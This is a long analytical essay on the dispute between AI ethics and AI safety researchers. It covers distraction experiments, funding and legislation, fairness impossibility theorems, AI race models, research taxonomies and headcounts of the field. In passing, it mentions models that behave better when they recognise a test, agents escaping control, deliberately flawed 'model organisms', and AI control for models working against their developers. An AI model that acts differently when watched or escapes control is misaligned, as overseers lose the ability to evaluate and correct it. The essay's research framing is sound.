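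Timnit Gebru argues in Wired's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022) that research priorities follow funding, and that much of the funding comes from billionaires connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. She describes grants for recruiting students at leading universities, and an AI safety workshop that offered $100,000 in prizes for the best papers. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argue in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that AI companies' talk of extinction misdirects regulators while people suffer wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and wage theft by management software.

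Together these critics claim that warnings of catastrophe reduce public concern about present harms, divert funding, draw away researchers, push present harms out of legislation, and benefit AI companies. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a donor might fund extinction research with money that would never have gone to fairness auditors, while a legislature that spends a week on extinction has one less week for other issues.

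### Public concern

The claim about public concern is the only one that researchers have tested in large experiments. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online studies from 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

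They divided the participants into four groups. One read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

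As intended, the headlines about existential risk raised people's belief that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They also raised belief that AI could cause immediate harms, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third. This belief should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms. However, the 0.12-point increase could easily be chance once Hoes and Gilardi allowed for the number of effects they tested.

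One result supports the distraction argument. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four would be expected to pass the usual 5% test by chance even if the headlines had no effect (69 × 0.05 = 3.45). After correction for multiple testing, this result narrowly missed the threshold, with a *P* value of 0.051. The larger third study found a rise of 0.11, with an uncorrected *P* value of 0.45. The 95% confidence interval calculated from those two numbers is about −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall of 0.42.

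In the third study, all four groups thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. They rated the impact of the two about equally. This is strange, because nothing could have a larger impact than extinction. Perhaps they were rating how seriously they took each outcome.

This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias. It is weaker evidence about attention, because a person can give every risk the highest rating, but a newspaper has limited space on its front page. Participants didn't have to choose between stories, and Hoes and Gilardi didn't follow them for months. The experiment also can't show how foundations allocate their budgets or parliaments their time. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes concludes only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

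Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about existential risk haven't produced lasting public engagement, and that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they're right, extinction may not hold much public attention, and people who want the public to act on it may do better by talking about present harms.

### Money and researchers

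The AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna answers the claim about funding in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?* (2018). She points out that much of the money for work on advanced AI came from donors who cared specifically about it, such as Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, and who would have been unlikely to fund work that applied only to present systems. She describes the two budgets as growing and hardly overlapping.

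Her argument is plausible for those donors, but even a small overlap could matter, because organisations that work on present harms are often small. Suppose donors spend $100 million a year on catastrophic risk and would otherwise have given 2% of it to work on present harms. That work would lose $2 million a year. By comparison, in August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year.

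That grant is some evidence against displacement. Ford's 2021 grant to the league was $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year, so Ford's annual support nearly quadrupled just after the burst of publicity about extinction in spring 2023. Its support for Gebru's institute rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work mostly on present harms. But interest of every kind in AI was growing at the time, and nobody knows how much these foundations would have given without the warnings.

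Krakovna's reply also doesn't cover public money. The British government could have audited welfare software with the £100 million it gave its AI taskforce, so its spending is more likely to displace work on present harms than money from a donor who has only one interest.

Gebru makes another complaint, which applies even if the two concerns don't compete for the same resources. She says that donors worried about catastrophe helped found and fund companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which then competed to build larger language models. If she is right, the money helped build the models that harmed people, as well as passing over those people. Her objection is to funding AI companies in the name of safety, and it applies much less to a donor who pays a theorist to study debate.

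Krakovna wrote that advanced AI safety was still a very small field and had drawn away a negligible number of researchers. She also thought that people who care most about social justice tend to choose algorithmic bias, while people who care most about the distant future choose superintelligence. Her first point is out of date because the field has grown a great deal since then. The second may still hold, and some recruitment has targeted people in other fields. Few of the complexity theorists whom AISI's Alignment Project sought, for example, would otherwise have audited loan decisions for bias. Students who haven't yet chosen a subject are easier to divert, and Gebru's example of university recruitment concerns them. To measure the effect, someone would have to ask new safety researchers what they would have done instead, preferably before they chose.

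### Legislation and the companies' interests

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that the warnings have weakened laws. He contrasts AI companies with tobacco companies, which in the 1950s answered evidence of harm by calling for more research. He says AI executives draw attention to future dangers that make current ones look small, and portray themselves as the only people able to control what they have built. He notes that government documents on AI risk from 2016 and 2021 didn't mention the collapse of society. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction and moments later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had written. Within months, he says, she pushed to weaken much of the European Union's AI Act.

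The order of events fits Kayser-Bril's explanation, but companies had plenty of reason to lobby against the Act whether or not they mentioned extinction. He presents no document connecting the lobbying to the talk of extinction, and he thinks executives more likely noticed what worked than agreed on a plan.

The text of the Act also suggests that legislators could deal with both kinds of risk. It classes software that judges people's creditworthiness as high-risk, which would include the bank's loan agent, though the duties this places on lenders don't yet apply. Separate provisions cover the most capable general-purpose models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in 2025, also dealt with both, covering bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangers from advanced systems.

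The best evidence that concern about catastrophe crowds out present harms comes from the agenda of the Bletchley summit. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects connected with catastrophe, and only one covered democracy, rights and fairness. The British organisers said that existing national and international bodies were better placed to handle present harms. That may be a good reason to limit the scope of one meeting, but it helps the people harmed only if those bodies act.

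California's SB 53 and similar state laws apply mostly to developers of the most advanced models, so they would do little for someone a bank had unfairly refused a loan. But they didn't necessarily take the place of a lending law. American banks already have to obey laws against discrimination, and the legislators who voted for SB 53 might otherwise have passed nothing.

Companies may benefit from their warnings whether or not they mean them, and critics have good grounds for suspicion. Musk signed *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 that asked for a six-month halt in training the most powerful models, but none of the executives who signed it stopped. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) says that when companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development, critics hear either hypocrisy or marketing.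 But it also reports that company staff work with unreleased models and discuss the dangers among themselves on nights and weekends, which they would be unlikely to do if the warnings were only marketing.

A company can profit from a sincere warning, since it signals to investors that the product is powerful, but that profit doesn't make the warning false. Warnings can also bring regulation that the company doesn't want. OpenAI's chief executive signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and two years later the company opposed SB 53, a law written largely to prevent catastrophes. So the warnings haven't reliably protected companies from regulation.

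### The opposite complaint

People who worry about catastrophe accuse people focused on present harms of neglecting the largest stakes. *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) collects complaints from both camps. Those worried about catastrophe complain that fixing only today's algorithmic harms could be like rearranging the deckchairs on the Titanic, and that their critics dismiss the danger with words such as "fearmongering" and "fetish" instead of giving arguments.

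The philosopher Huw Price criticizes a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which engineers warned in 1986 could be destroyed by cold weather. NASA officials said they were appalled by the recommendation to delay, managers overruled the engineers, and seven people died. Price thinks *Nature* dismissed the warnings of leading AI scientists without comparable expertise on the other side.

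Richards and colleagues think that giving priority to extinction risk may damage work on known harms but that "the converse is not true", because people will have plenty of warning. An AI would need automated mines, power stations, chip factories and shipping, or control of weapons of mass destruction, before it could do without humanity. Until then it would depend on people for everything it needs to run, and they could intervene at each step towards that automation.

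This is a serious objection to scenarios in which a clever program quickly causes extinction. It is less reassuring about smaller catastrophes, such as an attack that cuts off electricity to a continent, because an attacker could carry one out even if it couldn't survive without its victims. The promise of early warning also assumes that people will notice dangerous behaviour when it appears, which is harder with models that behave better when they recognise a test. If the warning comes late, spending an hour on bias instead of on escape also has a downside, so the asymmetry disappears.

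### Probability and moral weight

Much of this disagreement is about facts. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, divides the argument for catastrophe into three steps: an explosion of machine intelligence, superintelligence, and misalignment that kills people. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets a 51% chance of catastrophe (0.8³). Someone who gives each step a 20% chance still considers all three possible, but gets a 0.8% chance of catastrophe.

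People also disagree about what they are estimating. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One said that people rule it out as impossible. Another thought the most pressing risk today was companies using AI unethically, and a third pointed to structural harms that accumulate slowly. The third expert could put a high probability on catastrophe and still support most of what an AI ethicist wants to do.

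A probability becomes a priority only with a moral judgment about what is at stake. Richards and colleagues compare the argument for prioritising extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite cost multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so it outweighs everything else however unlikely it is. That is a good objection to anyone who relies on infinities, but the argument works with finite numbers. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive and its probability is *p*, the expected number of deaths is

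8,000,000,000 × *p*.

Price suggests commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a rough standard for acceptable risk. A one in 10 million chance of extinction would mean 800 expected deaths. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of outcomes such as extinction from human-level AI. If all of that 5% were extinction, there would be 400 million expected deaths.

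If the chance of catastrophe is 5%, people can think the risk enormous without caring about future generations, but if it is one in 10 million, they might need to care about them. Someone who counts a thousand future lives for every present one would multiply the 800 expected deaths by a thousand, while someone who thinks that people who may never exist have no claim on anybody would leave the figure at 800. The moral dispute about future people therefore matters most to those who think catastrophe very unlikely.

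A funder also can't infer from the size of a risk how much a grant will reduce it. If $10 million spent on theory lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million, it would save 8,000 lives in expectation, but if it lowered the chance by one in ten billion, it would save less than one. Nobody can measure changes this small, whereas the auditor can count the loan applicants who received a fair decision because of her work.

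The debate is also about fairness. Bristow and colleagues associate the safety side with the utilitarian goal of protecting as many people as possible, and the ethics side with values that give special weight to the worst off. Margaret Mitchell, who worked on AI ethics at Google, told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*) that ignoring present harms is "a privilege that some of us don't have". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a similar point about poorer countries, citing misinformation in Kenya and asking whose livelihoods people have in mind when they call extinction the most important risk.

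Extinction would kill the worst-off too, so concern for them doesn't automatically favour present harms. But a loan applicant wrongly refused by a bank has a claim against it, and the bank can't answer that claim by pointing to a larger danger elsewhere. People can accept the claim however likely they think extinction is.

The two sides also put the burden of proof in different places. A criminal court makes the prosecution prove its case because convicting an innocent person is so bad. An emergency room does the reverse, treating many healthy people as possible heart patients to avoid missing a real one. Price wants AI policy to resemble the emergency room, so that those who would set the risk aside must show it is negligible. Richards and colleagues look more at the harm a false alarm would do, such as bringing in nuclear-style controls on research. They and Price disagree less than their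 language suggests. Price's principle requires people to take the risk seriously but not to rank it first, and Richards and colleagues already accept that some research on it is worthwhile.

### Proposals for working together

Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, recommend treating AI risks as companies and governments treat other risks. An assessor places each risk on a grid by likelihood and impact. In their tentative version, runaway AI is unlikely but would have a very high impact, while discrimination is extremely likely but has a lower impact. The organisation then decides whether to tolerate each risk, reduce it, pass it to someone else (for instance, through insurance), or stop the activity that causes it. A chemical company manages risks this way when it cleans up spills this year while planning for the end of its business model.

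They want people to assess a risk separately from the politics of talking about it. People can use evidence to dispute the claim that runaway AI has a 1% chance of happening. Companies may also talk about runaway AI to avoid regulation, but that has no bearing on whether the 1% estimate is right. When people mix the two questions, critics of the companies end up attacking the estimate, and people who defend the estimate end up defending the companies too.

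Sætra and Danaher concede that some critics will refuse to fill in the grid because they see choosing which risks to include as already political. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres trace the ambition to build general AI to the twentieth-century eugenics movement and argue that supporters of general AI use the language of safety to evade accountability. Critics who believe this won't want to work on the grid with those supporters.

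In *Bridging the gap*, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas propose a less demanding "incompletely theorized agreement", in which the two sides would have to agree only on a policy. They argue that this kind of collaboration was key to the policy successes of earlier groups of experts.

Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and a fourth co-author condemned the pause letter even though they agreed with several of its recommendations, including systems for telling real media from synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves in 2021. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they thought the good recommendations were "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype". The letter combined a policy both sides supported with reasons they disagreed about. A bill that required watermarks and didn't mention "powerful digital minds" might have won the support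 of both.

#### Incident reporting as a test

Incident reporting seems an ideal policy for such an agreement. Fairness auditors want to know whom AI systems harm, while theorists want early signs of agents escaping control. The two interests already overlap in practice. In March 2026, the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, announced that it would work with Florida's state agencies on a form for reporting AI harms, aimed at dangerous companion apps.

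The first difficulty is defining an incident. The attack on Hugging Face happened on particular days to a particular company, so a law can require a report within, say, 72 hours. Discrimination by the loan agent has no such date. Suppose it refuses 30% of applicants from one neighbourhood and 20% of equally creditworthy applicants from another. Each refusal could look reasonable on its own, and an investigator would need about 290 applications from each neighbourhood to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. A law that covers only events would miss the harm the auditor cares about most. To catch it, the law would also have to make banks keep records of their decisions and publish or submit the totals.

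The two sides might also disagree about who should see the reports. A company that discovers a security flaw needs to keep the details secret until engineers have fixed it, while refused applicants can't complain about a pattern that only the regulator knows about. This is easy to solve if the law treats the two kinds of report separately. A law that required companies to report "serious incidents" would be easier to pass, but the regulator would have to decide what "serious" meant, and the two sides would then disagree about that. Stix and Maas warn about vague wording for this reason, and regard the kind of agreement they propose as a stopgap.

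With separate definitions, both sides could support the law without agreeing on the probability of extinction. Agreeing on how to use the reports would be harder. Suppose the regulator receives 5,000 complaints about loans and 20 reports of escaped agents in a year. It has enough staff to investigate 500 loan complaints, and an escape takes 25 times as much work as a loan complaint. Investigating every escape would use up all its staff (20 × 25 = 500) and leave nobody for the loans. The legislature could give each kind of case its own investigators, but to decide how many, it would still need some view of how likely a catastrophe is and what it owes to the people whom the bank has already refused.

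## Do the three divisions line up with one another?

People often picture AI safety as split between theorists who work on the technical problems of future superintelligence and experimenters and auditors who want better rules for systems already in use. If this were right, a researcher's position on one of the three divisions would predict their position on the other two.

Three two-way divisions allow eight combinations. If the divisions lined up, the two camps would fill only two of them. Here, "near-term" work concerns harm from AI systems already in use, and "long-term" work concerns danger from much more capable ones.

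### Theorems about present harms

One of the best-known results on algorithmic bias is a theorem. It concerns a dispute over COMPAS, a program American courts use to score how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely to have been rated high-risk as white defendants who didn't. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, checked data on 6,150 defendants and found that both sides were right.

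Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that this kind of conflict is almost unavoidable. Suppose the bank's loan agent handles 100 applications from each of two neighbourhoods, and more applicants from one would default.

| | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would default | 50 | 20 |
| Applicants who would repay | 50 | 80 |
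| Refused, would have defaulted | 40 | 16 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 10 | 4 |

In both neighbourhoods, 80% of the agent's refusals are correct, and it catches 80% of the people who would default. But it refuses 20% of Northside's reliable applicants (10 of 50) and only 5% of Southside's (4 of 80). The bank could remove this difference by refusing 12 more reliable people in Southside, but then only half of its refusals there would be correct (16 of 32).

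Kleinberg and colleagues proved a more general version for scores. Suppose the agent gives each applicant a probability of default. They ask for three things. The scores should be calibrated in each neighbourhood, so that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 really do default. The people who would default should have the same average score, *x*, in both neighbourhoods. The people who would repay should also have the same average score, *y*, in both. Calibration makes a neighbourhood's average score equal its default rate, *p*, so

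*p* = *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*.

In Northside, where *p* is 0.5, this gives *y* = 1 − *x*. In Southside, where *p* is 0.2, it gives *y* = (1 − *x*)/4. Both can hold only if *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, which means that the agent predicts every default perfectly. Otherwise, the conditions are compatible only if the two default rates are equal. The theorem applies to human loan officers as well as software, and a version of it still holds if the bank requires each condition to be met only approximately.

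An auditor who had tested a thousand lending programs and found none that met all three conditions could still hope that the next one would. The theorem gives her reason to stop looking and decide which condition matters most. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) goes further and proves that if the data on two groups differ at all, a program that passes any finite set of fairness tests will fail some other test.

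These theorems take the default rates as given. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) instead assumes that people respond to the decision rule, as borrowers might if the bank rewarded prompt repayment. It proves that some rules can then equalise both the error rates and the reliability of the decisions across groups, even those in very different circumstances. This is still theory about present harms, but it is closer to policy than to program design because the rule works by changing what people do.

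### Mathematical models of a race

Theorists have also studied governance. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The teams' enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where they don't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

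Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *se* to it, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

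*s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

If *μ* and *e* are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity reduces the chance to zero for two teams and 60% for five, so Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge. They also found that if the two teams know each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead.

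In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information. In their model, two firms adjust their speed continuously, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and self-interest can lead both to hold back. If firms can hide new capabilities for a while, restraint becomes harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. The teams in the 2013 model choose only once, so they can use information to cut corners but not to respond to a rival's move. Whether transparency helps therefore depends on how quickly real companies can react to each other, which researchers would have to observe.

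*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies a race model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan takes a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which three companies need 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research would stretch this period to 69 months and reduce the risk to 4.1%. Making every company devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, without limiting its speed, would reduce the risk only to 53.6%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions, so these figures aren't forecasts, but they illustrate why audits might do little to slow a race,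 since each company still gains as much as before from going faster.

### Experiments aimed at future catastrophe

Many people who fear a catastrophe work on experiments. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thinks that most current models are fairly well aligned but that the difficult problems haven't appeared yet. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he worries most about training AI on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company, because such training would reward the AI for gaining resources and influence. In early 2024 he gave this a 20–25% chance of becoming a catastrophic problem.

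Developers had done little of that training when he wrote, so he wanted experimenters to build "model organisms" in the meantime. These are models deliberately trained to have a particular flaw. Because researchers know the flaw, they can check whether a method finds or removes it, and then use the method on models whose flaws nobody knows.

Experiments on the governance of future AI are harder to design, because nobody can test a treaty between countries that have superintelligence. Researchers can use games instead. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had language models play companies in a development race lasting nine rounds on average. In any single round, a company always does better by developing unsafely, but each unsafe choice adds to the chance that it loses everything at the end. The models tended towards extreme strategies, while people's choices varied more. This finding would be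 useful if companies started asking models for strategic advice, but it is weak evidence about how companies would behave. Researchers can also examine today's companies. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* averages the safety scores that three outside groups gave five leading developers, and the averages range from 17% to 51%.

### The eight combinations

| Method | Focus | Timescale | Example |
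|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Technical | Long-term | Altair's agent foundations |
| Theory | Technical | Near-term | Kleinberg and colleagues on fairness |
| Theory | Governance | Long-term | Armstrong and colleagues on races |
| Theory | Governance | Near-term | *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* |
| Experiment | Technical | Long-term | Hubinger's model organisms |
| Experiment | Technical | Near-term | Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 study of bias |
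| Experiment | Governance | Long-term | *Humans Are More Diverse* |
| Experiment | Governance | Near-term | ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS |

The two-camp picture fits the first and last rows. Some of the other placements are debatable. ProPublica, for instance, tested a program, but its investigation belongs under governance because it mattered mainly for whether courts should rely on such scores. One example per row also shows only that a combination is possible, not how many people work on it.

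Two rows probably have few entries for practical reasons. Experiments on long-term governance have to rely on games and present-day companies. Near-term governance has less need for theory, because a regulator facing a harm that has already happened can often look at the records.

### Ngo's and Kosoy's axes

Experiment and theory are broad categories, and two people in the same one may have little in common. Someone who counts how often the loan agent closes files unread and someone who examines its internal computation are both experimenters, but Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the difference between them matters more than what they share. His *Defining alignment research* (2024) sorts AI research by whether it aims to make systems work, to understand their behaviour or to understand their cognition, meaning what happens inside them. It also sorts research by whether it concerns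 average performance or the worst thing a system might do, with a "pessimistic" category in between.

| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Scaling up models | Training on human feedback | Resisting deliberate attacks |
| Science of behaviour | Study of training algorithms | Scalable oversight | AI control |
| Science of cognition | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

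AI control, in the right-hand column, means limiting the damage a model could do even if it were working against its developers. Ngo calls work near the bottom right alignment research and work near the top left capabilities research. He focuses on the worst case because dangerous behaviour may be rare or hidden, and he focuses on cognition because a model's motives can't be read from its behaviour. He points out that psychologists once tried to explain people and animals entirely through rewards and punishments, and later found they had to study thinking too.

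On these axes, experimental interpretability researchers are close to pure theorists, since both groups distrust purely behavioural tests. But Ngo designed his axes for one problem, the danger of misaligned AI that rivals or surpasses people. They have no obvious place for ProPublica's investigation or a model of an AI race, so they can't replace the eight combinations.

The alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on Ngo's essay, keeps his general idea but would change both axes. She would replace the split between cognition and behaviour with one between "gears-level" work, which explains an underlying mechanism, and surface-level work, which only records that something happens. An engineer who finds that changing one training setting makes the loan agent read more files has worked on the agent's internals but hasn't explained why this happens. She would also replace the split between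 worst and average case with one between robust and fragile methods. A fragile method is good enough if people can tolerate failures and fix the system after each one, but not if even one failure would be unacceptable.

Kosoy adds an axis for whether research covers both the AI and the people it is supposed to serve, because people are often confused about what they want. The fairness theorems would rate highly on this axis, since they prove that a bank can't have everything it might reasonably want from its loan agent. She also adds an axis for precision. A mathematical law that predicts how a model improves with size is precise but doesn't explain the mechanism, while some of Paul Christiano's work aims for robustness but isn't yet precise. Kosoy isn't sure that precision needs its own axis, because a robust method probably has to be precise anyway.

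### Why some positions go together

The two-camp picture has some basis. Fairness auditors have always had real decisions to examine, while someone who worried about superintelligence in 2005 had nothing to test. Concern about the distant future was tied to theory largely because theory was the only method available. That reason weakens as models become more capable.

The survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* offers weak evidence of this. It surveyed 111 AI experts on whether existing machine learning methods can produce artificial general intelligence. On a five-point scale of agreement, safety researchers averaged 3.57 and other academics 2.40. People who think today's methods lead to dangerous AI have a good reason to experiment on today's models. But only about ten of the experts were safety researchers, and most of those came through one fellowship in Cambridge.

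#### Beliefs about the problem

If AI's abilities grow gradually, researchers will probably see dangerous behaviour in a mild form first and can study it, but if abilities jump, the mild form may never appear. Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, describes how Christiano's arguments that progress would be gradual and that AI would be built from known techniques helped turn the field towards experiments. Ngo thinks both predictions have proved right. Yet he is enthusiastic about agent foundations, because he hopes a theory of intelligence could help people align neural networks that engineers built without one.

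The choice between experiment and theory can depend even more on whether people could recover from a failure. Suppose each attempt by trial and error has a 50% chance of producing a safe system, while a theoretical programme takes as long as five attempts and has a 70% chance of succeeding the first time. If people can recover from failures, five independent attempts have a 97% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.5⁵), so trial and error is better. If the first failure is final, trial and error has only a 50% chance, so theory is better. Two people could therefore agree on all these numbers and still choose opposite methods because they disagree about whether the world would survive a mistake.

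Several leading experimenters think alignment is very hard, so that belief doesn't always lead researchers to give up on experiments. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Hubinger, Jan Leike and Ryan Greenblatt all expect the main difficulty to come with systems that surpass people. Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, writes in *Alignment is not solved* that his team made little progress in 2025 on overseeing hard tasks without clear right answers, and doesn't really know why.

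#### One shared belief, three kinds of work

John Wentworth, an independent alignment theorist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky both doubt that ordinary machine learning can reliably give an AI the goals its builders intend, but Wentworth is much more hopeful. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) looks for the smallest difference in their views that would explain this, and settles on whether an advanced AI will think in concepts that people can translate into their own. If it won't, he writes, nobody can even state a human goal in terms the AI uses, and a 99% chance of doom seems reasonable to him. He gives a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this.

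Yudkowsky replied that an AI might well have a concept of electrons. He expects much less overlap in concepts that depend on the thinker's own mind, such as "easy to understand", and he puts human values in that group. He also guessed that they disagreed more about training, but Wentworth answered that he doesn't expect training to work either. Wentworth hopes other techniques will work, such as finding the part of a network that searches for plans and giving it a new target.

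Knowing that someone thinks alignment is hard doesn't tell us which work they will choose. We also need to know what they think could still succeed and whether they believe a halt is possible. Wentworth does technical research, while Yudkowsky campaigns with MIRI for a halt to development. Hubinger thinks there is a serious chance that alignment is at least as hard as the Apollo programme was, and he works at a company that builds frontier models. He accepts the theorists' worry about the first attempt and wants a training process that people could trust to produce an aligned model even if they couldn't check the result. But he expects the best evidence for that process to come from testing it on model organisms beforehand.

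#### Values, training and money

Moral priorities affect which harms people work on more than how they work on them. ProPublica's reporters and Kleinberg and colleagues were both concerned with unfair risk scores, but the reporters analysed records while Kleinberg and colleagues proved a theorem. Moral priorities can still push people towards experiments indirectly. Someone who puts the worst-off first has a reason to choose near-term harms, and present harms can be studied with existing data.

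Professional training affects which ideas seem natural. Ngo (2026), in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, recalls that machine learning researchers once found it odd to talk about giving an AI instructions in plain language, because they specified goals with reward functions. In the survey of 111 experts, 63% had either never heard of the instrumental convergence thesis or only heard of it. The experts who knew least about such ideas were also the least worried. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may seek them out.

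Ngo also blames money. He says funders such as Open Philanthropy pushed safety researchers to engage with mainstream machine learning. In his view, the part of the field tied to effective altruism now has most of the money and jobs, and most of the new ideas come from outside that group. In *What just happened?*, he goes further and argues that safety researchers at AI companies found reasons to believe the work their employers wanted was also good for safety. He was at OpenAI for part of this history and includes himself in the criticism. But his account can't separate the influence of money from that of evidence, because models worth experimenting on appeared in the same years.

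*Expert Survey* (2025) suggests another reason for the preference for experiments. Its 53 experts rated areas of technical research for importance and tractability, each out of 5, and the survey multiplied the two ratings to rank the areas. Six of the top ten involved better tests of dangerous capabilities. Tests of hacking ability, for instance, received ratings of 4.50 and 4.25, for a score of about 19. An area of theory that every expert rated 5 for importance would need a tractability rating above 3.8 to beat that. Tests could therefore rank above theory even if the experts thought theory mattered more, because they know how to start on the tests.

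## What do counts, networks and interviews show about the field?

Researchers have tried to find out how many people work on each combination of method, focus and timescale, and whether those people work with others elsewhere in the field. They have counted staff, sorted papers, mapped co-authorship and interviewed one another. Their results all depend heavily on who they decided belongs to the field.

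### Counting staff

According to a September 2025 estimate, about 600 people worked in technical AI safety and about 500 in non-technical work, such as policy research, regulation and advocacy. These are full-time equivalents, so two people who each work half-time count as one. The same researcher's 2022 estimates were 300 and 100.

The researcher found organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many staff each one had. The technical list has 70 organisations, and those still active have 620 staff. The non-technical list has 45 organisations, with 489 staff. The number of technical staff had grown by about 21% a year since 2010. Extrapolating that rate for another year gives about 750 technical staff in September 2026.

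Only 12 of the 620, about 2%, work at organisations listed under agent foundations or theoretical research. But the list gives each technical organisation a single category, so this count leaves out theorists at organisations known for other work. For example, all 40 of Anthropic's staff on the list count as interpretability researchers, although the company also trains and tests models for good behaviour. The list also contains errors, such as two entries for Apart Research, one with 10 staff and the other with 40.

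Readers' more basic objection was that the estimate counts people at AI safety organisations rather than people who work on AI safety. One of them, who does technical safety research at a university, said that many academics do such work without using the label. The same reader thought the list was missing Chinese institutes and American centres for "responsible AI". Another reader pointed out an overcount. The list gives his Cambridge centre 25 non-technical staff, but he thought only perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the governance of very advanced AI. The researcher largely accepted both points.

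How company staff are counted makes an even bigger difference. Arb Research, which produced the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, estimates that more than 500 full-time equivalents work "in some sense" on what it calls iterative alignment (nudging a raw language model towards better behaviour by optimising its outputs). Most of them are on the teams that turn such models into products. The September estimate includes only 85 technical safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined.

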